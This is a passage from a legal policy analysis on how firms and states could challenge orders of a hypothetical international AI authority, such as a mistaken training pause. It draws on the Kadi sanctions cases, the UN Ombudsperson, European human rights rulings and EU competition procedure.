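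In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that international organisations have by default only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not generally cover commercial activity. Farmers and fishermen in India had sued the corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private businesses, over pollution from a power plant it had financed. Lower courts later dismissed the case because the claim did not rest on commercial conduct in the United States. The ruling would help a supplier sue an AI authority over an unpaid bill, but it would do little for a developer challenging a pause, because ordering a pause is regulatory rather than commercial. The founding agreement could also give the authority wider immunity than the default.

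Firms may be more likely to succeed if they challenge the national or regional measure that carries out the authority's order. In the *Kadi* cases, the European Union's courts annulled EU regulations that put UN sanctions into effect.

### A state's appeal under the Kyoto Protocol

States have better access to international procedures than firms, but that access can still be narrow. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries, had a compliance committee with an "enforcement branch". If the branch ruled against a country over its target, the country could appeal to the meeting of all the parties only if it believed it had been denied due process, not merely because it thought the ruling was wrong.

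The appeal was also hard to win. A large majority of the parties had to vote to override the decision, and a successful appeal only sent the case back to the branch. The decision stayed in force during the appeal, which protected the system from delay. But the vote meant that governments decided a legal complaint when they might have political reasons to support or oppose the country.

Croatia added 3.5 million tonnes to the past emissions figure used to calculate its target, relying on an allowance it had received under the older UN climate convention. The enforcement branch decided that the allowance did not carry over to the protocol and suspended Croatia from international emissions trading. Croatia appealed, claiming it had been denied due process, but much of its complaint concerned how the branch had interpreted the rules. The parties did not reach a decision, and Croatia eventually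 withdrew the appeal.

If states can complain only about procedure, they will therefore be tempted to present disagreements about substance as procedural ones. The Seabed Authority feared that NORI would do much the same. An AI agreement could reduce the temptation by allowing a separate appeal on facts and interpretation, at least where a mistake would have serious consequences. If State A's complaint is that the monitors counted two training runs as one, it should be able to appeal on that ground.

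### Who could sue over the mistaken pause

If the 30-day pause turns out to be a mistake, the firm will have lost $60 million. If it sues the authority in State A, immunity will probably defeat the claim. The firm can also sue State A for carrying out the pause, but the government will reply that the agreement required it to obey and that the mistake was the authority's. Whether the firm recovers anything would depend on State A's law.

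State A could challenge the authority only if the agreement provided a tribunal or an appeal. It could seek compensation for the firm as part of that claim, but it would be free to settle for an apology. State B could not bring a claim merely because its investors owned most of the firm, though an investment treaty might let those investors bring one against State A. The firm's customers would have an even weaker basis for a claim, because they own neither the chips nor the model.

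The drafters could close most of this gap with one clause giving any firm named in an order, or directly subject to it, the right to challenge the order before an independent tribunal, and giving the firm's home state the right to take part. The tribunal would also need the power to award compensation, because in this example the pause is already over.

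## Reasons and evidence in the Kadi rulings

Suppose the firm in State A does get a tribunal. To win there, it has to know what it is accused of, and someone independent has to check whether the evidence supports the accusation. A target can know the accusation without getting that check. If the authority writes that the firm used 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations at a named data centre between two dates, the firm knows the case against it. But neither the firm nor a judge who has only the letter can tell whether the figure comes from a power meter, a satellite or a competitor's tip.

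European courts spent more than a decade on this problem in the case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN Security Council keeps a list of people it associates with al-Qaeda, and every state has to freeze their money. Kadi sued the European Union, which had put the freeze into effect in Europe. This is called indirect review. The court has no power over the international decision, so it examines the regional or national measure that carries out the decision.

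### From the listing to the 2005 judgment

A committee of the Security Council's members listed Kadi on 17 October 2001 at the request of the United States, whose Treasury had designated him a terrorist five days earlier. The EU added his name to its own regulation on 19 October, and he went to court in December. This history comes from the last judgment in the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013).

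Kadi argued that the EU had denied him a hearing, a remedy in court and the use of his property. In September 2005 the EU's lower court, now called the General Court, dismissed his claim. It reasoned that the Security Council's resolution had left the EU no choice, so judging the regulation would mean judging the resolution. It checked the regulation only against *jus cogens*, the small set of rules that no state may ever depart from, such as the ban on torture, and found no breach. The court accepted that Kadi might lack full judicial protection, but held that *jus cogens* did not forbid this.

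### The 2008 reasoning

Three years later, the EU's highest court, then called the Court of Justice of the European Communities, reversed that decision in *Kadi v Council & Commission* (2008).

In reversing the lower court, the judges first distinguished the EU regulation from the UN resolution and said they were reviewing only the regulation. They said they had no power to review the resolution, even against *jus cogens*, so on this point they were more cautious than the lower court. They added that annulling the regulation would not challenge the resolution's priority in international law, because the UN Charter lets each member choose how to carry out the Security Council's decisions.

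The judges' next premise was that fundamental rights bind every EU measure, whatever its origin. Under the EU's founding treaty, measures were lawful only if they respected those rights, and no international agreement could override the treaty's constitutional principles. Even if the UN Charter were part of EU law, the judges said, it would rank above ordinary regulations but below the treaty and the rights that form part of it.

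The European Commission replied that the courts should still decline to intervene because listed people could now ask the UN committee to reconsider. The judges found that this procedure was essentially diplomatic. Any committee member could veto a removal, the applicant could not take part, and the committee did not have to disclose its evidence or explain a refusal.

The EU had never told Kadi what the evidence against him was, so he could not answer it. The judges could not examine it either, because the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, maintained that courts should not examine such evidence and produced none. The failure to give reasons therefore denied Kadi both a fair hearing and effective judicial review. The judges accepted that the EU could freeze his money before telling him, since a warning would let him move it, and that security might justify withholding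 some details. But neither point could justify withholding all the evidence from him for seven years.

The court therefore held that the regulation was unlawful as far as it concerned Kadi and Al Barakaat, a Swedish foundation that had also sued. Kadi had won a right to an explanation, but the court kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure, and said that the listing might still prove justified.

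### The new listing and the 2010 judgment

On 21 October 2008 the UN committee released a few paragraphs summarizing its reasons. The Commission sent the summary to Kadi the next day and gave him until 10 November to comment. He disputed every allegation and supplied documents showing that authorities in Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had declined to pursue him for financial crime or support for terrorism. He also asked to see the evidence. On 28 November the Commission listed him again, in a regulation that came into force exactly three months after the court's judgment and applied retroactively from May 2002.

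The Commission had not shown Kadi the evidence because it had none. The US government had made its case to the UN committee, which had passed on only the summary, and the Commission had relied on that.

Kadi sued again, and in September 2010 the General Court annulled the new listing. It found that the Commission had respected his rights "only in a purely formal and superficial sense". The Commission had treated the UN committee's findings as binding and had never seriously considered that Kadi's answers might be right. The General Court also held that the allegations were too vague and that withholding the evidence breached his rights.

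The Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom appealed, with support from 13 other governments. They argued that a freeze was a precaution rather than a punishment, that judges should step in only for obvious errors, and that the EU could not disclose evidence it had never received.

### The 2013 test

The Court of Justice of the European Union partly accepted the last of those arguments in July 2013. It held that failing to disclose evidence the EU did not possess was not in itself a breach of Kadi's rights. But the burden of proof was on the EU, not Kadi. If he challenged the listing, the EU had to justify it and would lose if it could not.

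Under the 2013 test, the EU authority must send the target the summary of reasons, let the target respond, and examine the response carefully and impartially. If the response raises doubts, the authority should consider asking the UN committee, and through it the state that proposed the listing, for more information. The reasons must be concrete and specific to the target. At least one of them must rest on "a sufficiently solid factual basis" and be enough on its own to support the listing. The court can ask for secret material, and the authority cannot refuse on grounds of secrecy. If the authority does not produce the material, the judges decide without it.

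The court then went through the UN committee's allegations one at a time.

| Allegation | Specific enough? | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kadi directed the Muwafaq Foundation, which had ties to al-Qaeda | Yes | Nobody produced evidence of the ties |
| In 1992 he hired a man with links to Osama bin Laden to run the foundation's European offices | Yes | This might have justified a listing in 2002, but it was too old to justify one in 2008 |
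| A militant leader said in 1995 that the foundation supported fighters in Bosnia | Yes | The court had no means of checking the statement |
| People may have planned an attack on a US facility at a bank in which he held shares | Yes | A suspicion can be a valid reason, but no evidence supported this one |
| His companies in Albania passed money to extremists | No | The summary did not identify the companies, the dates or the recipients |

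Four of the five allegations against Kadi were specific enough to satisfy the duty to give reasons, but none had sufficient evidence behind it. That duty is therefore weak protection by itself, because a detailed accusation can still be false. The AI authority's letter to the firm could name the building, the dates and the number of operations even if the monitors had mistaken two runs for one.

The court's treatment of the 1992 appointment matters for AI too, because evidence that justifies a measure at the start may not justify keeping it. Suppose the authority bars a model because it can find software flaws that defenders cannot yet fix. A year later, the flaws may be fixed and every competitor may sell a model with the same ability. Under the Kadi approach, the authority would need current evidence to renew the ban.

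By the time of the judgment, the UN had already removed Kadi from its list. It did so in October 2012 through the UN Ombudsperson, an office the Security Council had created during the litigation (Boon, Opinio Juris, July 2013). The ruling therefore did not change his status, though the court thought that an annulment could help restore a person's reputation. Kadi had spent 11 years on the UN list, and European courts had ruled in his favour twice during that time.

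### The objection from the UN Charter

Article 103 of the UN Charter provides that a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other international agreement. The Council argued that the European courts were ignoring this rule and putting themselves in the place of the Security Council. It said that if each region's judges could test UN sanctions against their own law, the sanctions would no longer apply uniformly and immediately, and states belonging to both the UN and the EU would be unable to obey both.

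Some scholars who liked the outcome also saw a drawback in how the court treated international law. Tridimas (2009), in *Terrorism and the ECJ*, called the court's approach to international law in the 2008 judgment "decidedly 'sovereignist'" and its approach to rights "unmistakably liberal". Tridimas and Gutierrez-Fons (2008), in *EU Law, International Law, and Economic Sanctions Against Terrorism*, detected some scepticism towards international law in the judgment but welcomed the ruling. They found it hard to justify abandoning the EU's own standards of protection once the EU had the power to impose the sanctions.

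Kadi answered the objection by arguing that European judges only required the EU to carry out the Security Council's decisions in a way that respected EU law, and did not substitute their own political judgment for the Council's. This is correct as a matter of legal form, but it would not help a government that had to release the money and so broke its duty to the UN. It also understates what the judges were doing, since in 2010 the General Court openly accepted that effective review had to extend, indirectly, to the UN committee's own assessments and the evidence behind them.

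A better reply is that the UN had made the problem more likely by offering no adequate review of its own. The General Court said that it had to look this closely "so long as" the UN procedure clearly failed to guarantee judicial protection. In 2013 the higher court called its review "all the more essential" because the UN's procedure, though improved, still fell short. An international body can therefore reduce the risk of interference by providing a good appeal itself, but it cannot be sure of eliminating that risk, because the EU's judges have never promised to defer.

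The legal part of the objection would be weaker for an AI authority, because Article 103 gives priority only to obligations under the UN Charter. An ordinary AI treaty would not have that priority unless the Security Council ordered states to comply with it. European courts were willing to review measures backed by the Security Council, so they would presumably be at least as willing to review a pause ordered under such a treaty.

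The practical part would be stronger. If a court in one region lifted a pause, the developer could finish its model while competitors elsewhere remained under similar orders, and their governments would have less reason to keep enforcing them. Courts in a country with a leading AI company might also be tempted to find every order against that company poorly reasoned. The 2013 test limits this temptation, since judges must examine the facts and a single good reason is enough to uphold a measure. But under the same test, an authority that withholds its evidence from its members cannot count on them to defend its orders in court.

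### Nada and Al-Dulimi

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, faced the same conflict in two Swiss cases. It ruled in favor of the people on the UN's lists both times without deciding whether the UN Charter outranks the European Convention on Human Rights.

In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights heard a complaint from Youssef Nada, an elderly Italian and Egyptian businessman who lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres in Switzerland. After the UN listed him in 2001, a travel ban barred him from Switzerland, so he could not leave the enclave even to visit the rest of Italy. The UN office that handled removal requests refused to tell him which country had proposed his listing or why.

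Swiss prosecutors investigated Nada for more than three years and closed the case in May 2005 because they found the accusations unsubstantiated. The Swiss government kept the ban because his name was still on the UN list. Nada alleged that Switzerland did not tell the UN committee the result of its investigation until 2 September 2009, and the government did not dispute this. The committee removed him from the list on 23 September, according to a judge's separate opinion on the legal database Lexploria.

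All 17 judges found that Switzerland had violated Nada's rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy, according to The Local's *Bern violated Youssef Nada's rights* (2012). The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that Switzerland's freedom in applying the ban was "admittedly limited but nevertheless real". Switzerland could, for example, have granted wider exemptions for medical treatment, reported its findings sooner or helped Nada seek removal from the sanctions list. Because it had not tried hard enough to reconcile its obligations, the court did not have to decide which took priority.

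Some of the court's own members doubted this convenient reasoning. In *Nada v. Switzerland*, Bratza, Nicolaou and Yudkivska (2012) agreed that Switzerland had violated Nada's rights but had "considerable doubts" that the resolutions left it any freedom. The separate opinion published on Lexploria criticised one piece of the court's evidence, a motion in the Swiss parliament asking for discretion over UN sanctions. Parliament adopted the motion in March 2010, after Nada had been removed from the sanctions list.

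The later case involved a company and made the conflict harder to avoid. The UN said that Khalaf Al-Dulimi had been head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services, and in 2004 it listed him and Montana Management, a Panamanian company he ran. A Security Council resolution required states to confiscate the assets of those listed and send them to a fund for Iraq. In 2006 Switzerland ordered the confiscation of about 270 million Swiss francs, almost all of which belonged to the company. Al-Dulimi had asked unsuccessfully to testify before the UN committee. The Swiss Federal Court then checked only that he and the company were on the list and owned the assets, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016).

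Switzerland argued that it had acted as a kind of agent of the UN and was not responsible for the result. The court rejected this argument because a state is responsible for everything its own institutions do, even to meet an international obligation. If State A were a party to the European Convention, it could not defeat the firm's claim merely by saying that the AI authority had told it to impose the pause.

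In the Al-Dulimi case, the European Court of Human Rights found by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland had violated the right to a hearing, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi case* (2016). The Swiss authorities should have checked that the listings were not arbitrary before acting on them, according to European Sanctions' *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing* (2016). This seems a lower standard than the "sufficiently solid factual basis" required in Kadi. The court also dismissed the applicants' claim for damages.

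The court again tried to avoid the conflict, by reading the resolutions as compatible with the Convention. Kūris (2016), in *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland*, agreed with the result but had reservations about this approach. It works only if the text allows such a reading. If an AI agreement expressly barred national courts from examining the authority's orders, European judges would have to decide which obligation came first. An agreement with no provision on national courts would be easier to reconcile with the Convention, and the authority's orders would then have to pass at least a check for arbitrariness.

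### Evidence the target cannot see

The Kadi judges never had to handle closed evidence, because the EU had none to give them, but the 2013 judgment sets out how a court should treat it. The judges inspect the material and decide whether the reasons for secrecy are good. If they are not, the authority can either disclose the material to the target or proceed without it. If the reasons are good, the judges may rely on the material, but they must consider substitutes such as a summary and whether to give the evidence less weight because the target could not answer it.

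Letting only the judge see the evidence protects secrecy best, but nobody then argues the target's side. A judge can notice that a report is missing or does not match the accusation, but may not notice a technical mistake that the target would spot immediately. A summary of the evidence allows the target to respond, though its value depends on how much detail it keeps. Some countries, including the United Kingdom, also use special advocates. These are security-cleared lawyers who see the closed evidence and challenge it on the target's behalf, but generally cannot discuss it with the target after seeing it.

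Satellite intelligence is a fairly easy case for a summary. Suppose the agreed limit is 10²⁴ operations, and the authority estimates from heat images of a data centre that a firm used 1.2 × 10²⁴ in one run. The state that owns the satellite wants to hide how sharp its images are and how often it takes them. The authority can still tell the firm the building, the dates, the estimated power use and the estimated computation. If the firm actually carried out two permitted runs of 6 × 10²³ each, it can say so and produce its logs. It does not need the images to do this, because it knows what happened in its own building.

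A summary would be less useful if the firm disputed the estimate itself. Estimating the number of operations from heat requires assumptions about the chips, the cooling system and the software's efficiency. A special advocate with an engineer could test these assumptions and ask whether the images could distinguish one run from two, which a judge alone probably could not do. The authority could also keep the images secret but disclose its method of calculation, so that the firm's engineers could look for errors.

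The greater difficulty is that the state with the satellite may refuse to show its images even to judges, just as the EU never received the evidence against Kadi. The authority should settle whether a tribunal can see the images before it relies on them. If the state refuses, the authority can use the images as a lead for an inspection and base its order on the meter readings or logs that the inspectors find.

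Another company's model weights are much harder to handle. Suppose the firm claims that it trained its model from scratch within the computation limit, but the authority believes that it started with weights stolen from a company in State B. Counting the computation used to train the stolen model would put the firm over the limit. The authority's evidence is that the two sets of weights resemble each other. The authority cannot give the firm the other company's weights to check this, because anyone who has them can run the model. If the accusation were false, disclosure would give the firm a competitor's most valuable asset.

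A summary stating that the weights are "98 percent similar" would not help the firm much unless it also knew how the authority measured similarity and what score two unrelated models would get. The similarity may also have an innocent explanation, such as both companies having started from the same published model. A judge who inspected the files in private would see billions of numbers. A special advocate would need expert help to know which questions to ask, and could not show the files to the firm's engineers, who might be able to explain the similarity if they saw them.

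A neutral laboratory would work better. Both companies would deposit their weights on isolated machines, and the firm and the authority would agree on the tests before anyone saw a result. The tests should include the published model and some unrelated ones, so that everyone could see how much resemblance is ordinary. The laboratory would give both sides the scores but not the weights. The firm could then challenge the method, where a mistake is most likely, without seeing the other company's weights.

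The company in State B would have to cooperate, although nobody has accused it of anything. It might refuse because it does not trust the laboratory's security, or because it would rather keep its competitor under suspicion than risk an acquittal. Under the Kadi rule, the tribunal would then have to disregard the comparison. The founding agreement could avoid this by requiring any company that accuses another of theft to submit its weights for testing.

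## Review without a court by the UN sanctions Ombudsperson

The UN Ombudsperson, who recommended Kadi's removal from the list, independently examines a listing and recommends whether the Security Council's sanctions committee should keep it. The committee makes the decision, whereas a court conducting judicial review can annul a measure even if the body that imposed it disagrees. The Ombudsperson's review also differs from diplomatic lobbying, in which one government asks another for a favour and the answer may depend more on their relations than on the evidence.

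Listed people could once get off the list only through lobbying. From 2002, they could ask their state of citizenship or residence to raise the matter with the state that had proposed the listing, according to *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026). This did not help anyone whose own government refused to act. States can still arrange removals among themselves. On 24 October 2026, the committee removed three men at the request of the state that had proposed them (UN press release, in Mr. Sanctions, *October 26, 2026*, 2026). Two had been listed as regional leaders of Al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian armed group that was itself no longer listed. The committee did not explain the removals in its announcement.

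The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, a year after Kadi first won in the European Court of Justice. The office covers only the list of people and organisations that the Council associates with al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

### From petition to decision

A listed person or company can petition the office directly, without a government's permission or a lawyer. The Ombudsperson sends the petition to the committee and has four months to gather information from the state that proposed the listing, the petitioner's home state and others (Office of the Ombudsperson, March 2024). The period can be extended, or shortened if no state that proposed the listing objects to removal.

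The Ombudsperson then begins a two-month dialogue with the petitioner, which can also be extended. The Ombudsperson puts the case to the petitioner, hears the answer and usually tries to travel for an interview, because the office considers meeting face to face critical for judging credibility. The Ombudsperson then writes a "comprehensive report" that analyses the evidence and recommends keeping or removing the name. After translators put the report into the UN's official languages, the Ombudsperson presents it to the committee in person.

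The dates of three recent cases show how long this takes.

| Stage | Yassine Chekkouri | Lionel Dumont | An unnamed petitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition sent to the committee | 23 June 2023 | 28 December 2023 | 12 February 2024 |
| Information gathering ended | 23 December 2023 | 28 June 2024 | 12 August 2024 |
| Report submitted | 23 April 2024 | 28 October 2024 | 12 December 2024 |
| Report presented | 21 June 2024 | 23 December 2024 | 7 March 2025 |
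| Decision | Removed, 23 August 2024 | Removed, 21 February 2025 | Kept on the list, 7 March 2025 |

Sanctions remain in force throughout the review. At $2 million a day, a pause as long as Chekkouri's 14-month case would cost the firm in State A about $850 million. An AI authority could copy the sequence but would need to shorten it to days or weeks. This should be possible for a dispute about computer logs, since the Ombudsperson spends much of the time waiting for governments to reply.

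### The voting rule

Before 2011, any member of the committee could block a removal. Kimberly Prost, then Ombudsperson, proposed changes that led the Security Council to reverse this rule. Under the new rule, called reverse consensus, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report unless all 15 members agree to keep them. A member that cannot persuade the other 14 can ask for the matter to go to the Security Council, which then has 60 days to decide while the sanctions continue.

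The committee and the Security Council have the same member states but different voting rules. The five permanent members have vetoes in the Council, so if one of them wants to keep a name on the list, a referral gives it a better chance than it has in the committee.

According to Biersteker and van den Herik, the committee has never rejected a recommendation by the Ombudsperson to remove a name. They conclude that the process provides an effective remedy in practice, although the Ombudsperson cannot make binding decisions. However, the EU's highest court held in 2013 that the process still did not provide effective judicial protection.

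The rule does not help a petitioner whom the Ombudsperson recommends keeping on the list, because the listing then continues. Dumont waited exactly 60 days after the presentation of his report, while the committee refused the unnamed petitioner on the day it heard the Ombudsperson. The petitioner can apply again with relevant new information but cannot appeal to anyone else. An unfavourable recommendation is therefore almost as decisive as a judgment, even though the Ombudsperson is officially only an adviser.

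### The test

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. The Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) explained in its September report that it does not review the committee's original decision or assume what evidence the committee had. National court judgments are relevant but do not bind the Ombudsperson, who looks at the information behind them and weighs it against the petitioner's account.

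A petitioner can therefore succeed by showing either that the alleged link to al-Qaeda never existed or that it has ended. The second is difficult for prisoners to show, because they have little opportunity to support a terrorist group even if they want to, so their inactivity is weak evidence of change. The Office of the Ombudsperson (2017) wrote that it looked for specific signs of change in such cases, such as avoiding radical inmates or accepting responsibility for past conduct.

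A test based on present facts would help an AI developer that had corrected a problem. For example, a company that had deleted a prohibited model could ask the authority to lift its restrictions without proving that they were wrong from the start. The test would help the firm in State A less, because a finding that a pause is no longer justified does not establish that it was a mistake. To claim its $60 million, the firm would need a ruling on the original decision.

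### The record

By 7 February 2018, the committee had granted 57 requests and refused 17 through this process (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2018). By 26 September 2024, the office had accepted 111 petitions, and the committee had granted 71 and refused 31. By 28 March 2025, the office had accepted 112, and the committee had granted 72 and refused 33 (Office of the Ombudsperson, *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur*, 2025). The committee removed another petitioner on 9 June 2025 (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*), which would bring the number granted to at least 73.

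Petitioners won 77 percent of the cases completed by February 2018 but only 15 of the next 31 (48 percent), a drop that the overall success rate doesn't show. One possible reason is that the people with the strongest cases applied first. The office has also reported more requests from people it had already turned down. Without the reports on individual cases, it is hard to tell whether the Ombudspersons also became stricter.

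Only eight of the 112 petitions included a company or other organisation. The committee has removed 28 organisations through the process, but 23 of them were part of a single petition by Ahmed Ali Nur Jim'ale, who was listed with a group of banks, telephone companies and other businesses. Biersteker and van den Herik note that the procedure seems designed more for individuals and leaves questions about who may represent an organisation. An AI authority would have to answer these questions at the outset, because a developer's managers, owners and creditors might disagree about whether to contest an order.

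The most recent Ombudsperson named in these reports is Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia. The UN Secretary-General appointed him in January 2022 after consulting the committee, according to the Malay Mail (2022). He resigned in March 2025, effective 1 October. The office's current mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

### Weak independence

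The Security Council requires the Ombudsperson to act independently and take no instructions from governments, but the UN Secretariat, the organisation's administrative arm, employs the Ombudsperson on a consultant's contract. The UN division that staffs the office also serves the committee whose listings the office reviews. In 2024 the Ombudsperson, Malanjum, complained that this could make the committee appear able to influence him. By March 2025 his position was less secure because his contract depended on budget approval and the UN could not guarantee longer-term funding.

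Lack of money has also affected individual cases. A cash shortage at the UN forced Malanjum to cancel interviews with a petitioner and a character witness. The committee extended the dialogue by two months so that he could travel later. The petitioner agreed to the delay, and Malanjum did not think it made the process unfair. Slow translation has delayed other decisions.

The UN replies that practical safeguards compensate for the contract's weaknesses. Since 2016 the Ombudsperson has had a say in recruiting and appraising the office's staff and full control over its website. The Secretariat has also promised that the staff will work only on the office's business. These measures help, but Malanjum pointed out that they depend on the goodwill of current officials. The committee has accepted every removal the Ombudsperson recommended. That is reassuring, but it does not prove that the safeguards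 are enough, because a reviewer without job security might avoid recommendations that the committee would dislike.

The committee considered stronger guarantees in 2016 but could not agree on any. It needed consensus to change the Ombudsperson's contract, so one member could block any change. But if members disagree about a removal the Ombudsperson has recommended, the petitioner comes off the list by default.

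Leaving the Ombudsperson's post vacant can be worse than giving its holder a weak contract. The post was empty for at least six months after Catherine Marchi-Uhel left in August 2017. One petitioner's case stayed in the information-gathering stage for more than ten months, and he objected to any further extension. An AI authority would need a deputy who could take over immediately, since a developer could lose its entire lead while governments looked for a new reviewer.

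### Secret reports and missing evidence

The office does not publish its reports. For years, petitioners did not receive them either and had to rely on committee-approved summaries. In 2016 the committee stopped including large extracts from the Ombudsperson's analysis in these summaries. It later removed a main reason from one summary, although nobody had claimed that disclosing it would threaten security or reveal confidential information.

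Since 2021, petitioners have received the report itself with sensitive passages removed, and the Security Council made this a formal rule in 2024. This largely answers the complaint that petitioners cannot understand the decision. But future petitioners still cannot learn from earlier cases, and outsiders cannot check whether the Ombudsperson treats similar people alike. Malanjum suggested publishing edited reports on people the committee has taken off the sanctions list, but acknowledged that some states might then share less information. His proposal also seems sensible for an AI authority, provided it removes trade secrets and delays reports that would expose a weakness in a model.

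The office also depends on governments for much of its evidence. It has arrangements with 22 states or other providers for access to classified material, plus one made for a specific case, but these do not oblige anyone to hand over a particular file. In the two cases completed between March and September 2024, seven states did not respond, and others opposed a removal but gave no evidence. The office says it cannot hold a state's silence against the petitioner and may take it as a sign that no evidence exists.

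That rule protects petitioners from rumours, but it can also lift sanctions that were justified, because a government with good evidence may prefer losing the case to revealing an informant. For an AI authority, this would mean lifting an order against a real violator. The authority could reduce the risk by letting its reviewer demand logs and inspect the facility, since a developer's own records may settle the question without the informant.

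The reviewer also needs access to the petitioner, and a reviewer who can only request cooperation cannot guarantee a hearing. In one case before 2018, the Ombudsperson could not get access to the petitioner, so he never had a chance to learn the case against him or respond. The committee refused an exceptional measure she had proposed to make up for this.

### The Focal Point for the other lists

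The Ombudsperson's most obvious limitation is its narrow coverage. According to Biersteker and van den Herik, 536 of the 879 people and organisations under individual UN sanctions in 2025 were outside its remit because they were on lists connected with armed conflicts, weapons proliferation and other matters. They have to use the Focal Point, which the Security Council created in 2006. For most of its existence, the Focal Point essentially just forwarded requests to the relevant committee without assessing them.

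In July 2024, the Council expanded the Focal Point's role. It now has up to four months to gather information and two months for dialogue with the petitioner, much like the Ombudsperson, and then writes a confidential report. But it cannot make a recommendation, and reverse consensus does not apply, so one committee member's disagreement can keep a petitioner listed despite a convincing case. The new post was still unfilled, largely because the Council's permanent members disagreed about it, when Biersteker and van den Herik finished their article, published in March 2026.

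Defenders of this difference usually argue that other sanctions are part of continuing negotiations. Governments may want to offer removal from a list in return for a ceasefire or a halt to a weapons programme, and an independent reviewer could remove the name before they get anything in exchange. That explains why diplomats want discretion, but it doesn't help someone listed because of mistaken identity. A reviewer could correct factual mistakes, while the committee decides whether to remove someone as part of a peace agreement.

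People on the other UN sanctions lists have continued to go to court. Biersteker and van den Herik counted 13 court challenges to UN listings that concluded between 2017 and 2023, and none involved the list the Ombudsperson covers. They see this as evidence that the office works, and note that some courts have told people to apply to the Ombudsperson before suing. The numbers are small, but they support the idea that a credible internal review can keep disputes out of national courts.

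### Reverse consensus in an AI council

MIRI's November draft would create a council whose initial members are the United States and China, each with a veto. Suppose the council has paused a firm's training run in State A and an independent reviewer recommends lifting the pause. If lifting it requires consensus, either country can keep the pause in place. Under reverse consensus, the pause would end unless both countries agreed to continue it, so the firm would need only one of them to accept the reviewer's conclusion.

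This rule would be an improvement for firms from other countries, but two governments can agree to reject a recommendation much more easily than 15 can. The United States and China might both welcome a few months' delay for a competitor in State A. The UN committee includes ten elected members that serve two-year terms, and any one of them can prevent the others from rejecting a recommendation. The rule would therefore fit the 15-member council in MIRI's website draft better. In the two-member version, states without leading AI companies should also have a vote on whether to reject the reviewer's recommendation.

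American and Chinese firms would gain less, because their governments could have vetoed the pause. Reverse consensus would matter to them if their government had approved a pause and later wanted to end it. That government could then end the pause alone, but only if the reviewer recommended it, so the reviewer would face heavy pressure. A single fixed term, a guaranteed budget and staff who do not work for the council would help the reviewer resist. The agreement should also let an outside body fill a vacancy, since otherwise either country could disable the process by blocking every candidate.

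Persuading the two powers to accept the rule would be harder. The Security Council adopted it for one list after European courts had put the enforcement of its sanctions at risk, and kept a way to bring disputed cases back to the Council. It has not extended the rule to weapons proliferation, which resembles advanced AI more closely than the finances of suspected terrorists do. An AI council might accept it first for temporary pauses, which the authority could impose again if new evidence appeared. Letting disagreement end a ban on publishing a model's weights would be much riskier, because nobody could recall the copies if the reviewer turned out to be wrong.

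## Rights of defence in European Commission cases against companies

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gathers its own evidence, whereas the UN Ombudsperson has to ask governments for it. In competition cases the Commission can search a company's offices, charge the company with breaking the law, decide whether it did, and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Since August 2026 it has also enforced rules for developers of advanced AI models. It is probably the closest existing equivalent of an AI authority that deals directly with firms.

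### From inspection to decision

Regulation 1/2003 governs EU cases about cartels and about dominant firms that abuse their position. A case may begin with a surprise inspection, in which officials enter the company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. If the inspection is compulsory, the Commission's order must state its subject and purpose, and the company can challenge the order in court. Staff must answer factual questions, but the Commission cannot force the company to admit that it broke the law.

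If the evidence looks strong enough, the Commission sends the company a statement of objections, its formal charge sheet. According to Steptoe's *Rights of defence in EU antitrust proceeding*, this document must be exact and complete, even if it is short. It also sets out the planned remedies and whether the Commission intends to impose a fine, according to legalblog.ie's *EU Commission Enforcement [EU]*. The final decision may rely only on objections that the company has had a chance to answer. Suppose an AI authority bound by the same rule charged the firm in State A with one oversized training run. If the authority later accepted that there were two permitted runs but decided that the firm had misreported one, it would have to send a new charge and wait for an answer.

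The company can then examine the Commission's file. The OECD describes this as a right to the full file, subject to legitimate confidentiality interests. Access matters most for documents that officials collected but did not use, since some of them may help the company. The company cannot see the Commission's internal papers.

The company has at least four weeks to reply in writing and can request an oral hearing in its reply. Complainants and other interested parties may also attend, but European Commission guidance requires them to take part rather than just watch. Under the rules of procedure published by EUR-Lex (2015), the hearing officer, who chairs the session, can let all sides, including the Commission's staff, question one another.

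Hearing officers work for the Commission but outside the team that investigates the case. *Role, appointment and duties of the hearing officer* requires them to act independently, gives them access to every file and lets them send observations to the commissioner in charge. They also settle disputes about deadlines and access to documents, but they do not decide whether the company broke the law. Albers and Williams (2010), who had both held the post, described the oral hearing as one of the system's checks and balances.

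The commissioners, whom the member governments nominate, make that decision. They consult national competition authorities before they vote, but they usually have not attended the hearing, so they rely heavily on the case team's draft. The company can appeal to the General Court, which can annul the decision and change the fine. A further appeal to the Court of Justice is limited to points of law.

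### Whether one body may do all this

The European Commission (2011) decision on hearing officers describes a system in which the Commission both investigates and decides cases, subject to review by the courts. The objection is that officials who have spent years building a case are bad judges of it, even if they are honest. They have already explained away the weak points to themselves and their managers, and dropping the case would mean admitting that the years were wasted. The hearing officer can make them disclose a document but cannot change their minds. The World Bank avoids part of this problem by sending contested cases to a separate board.

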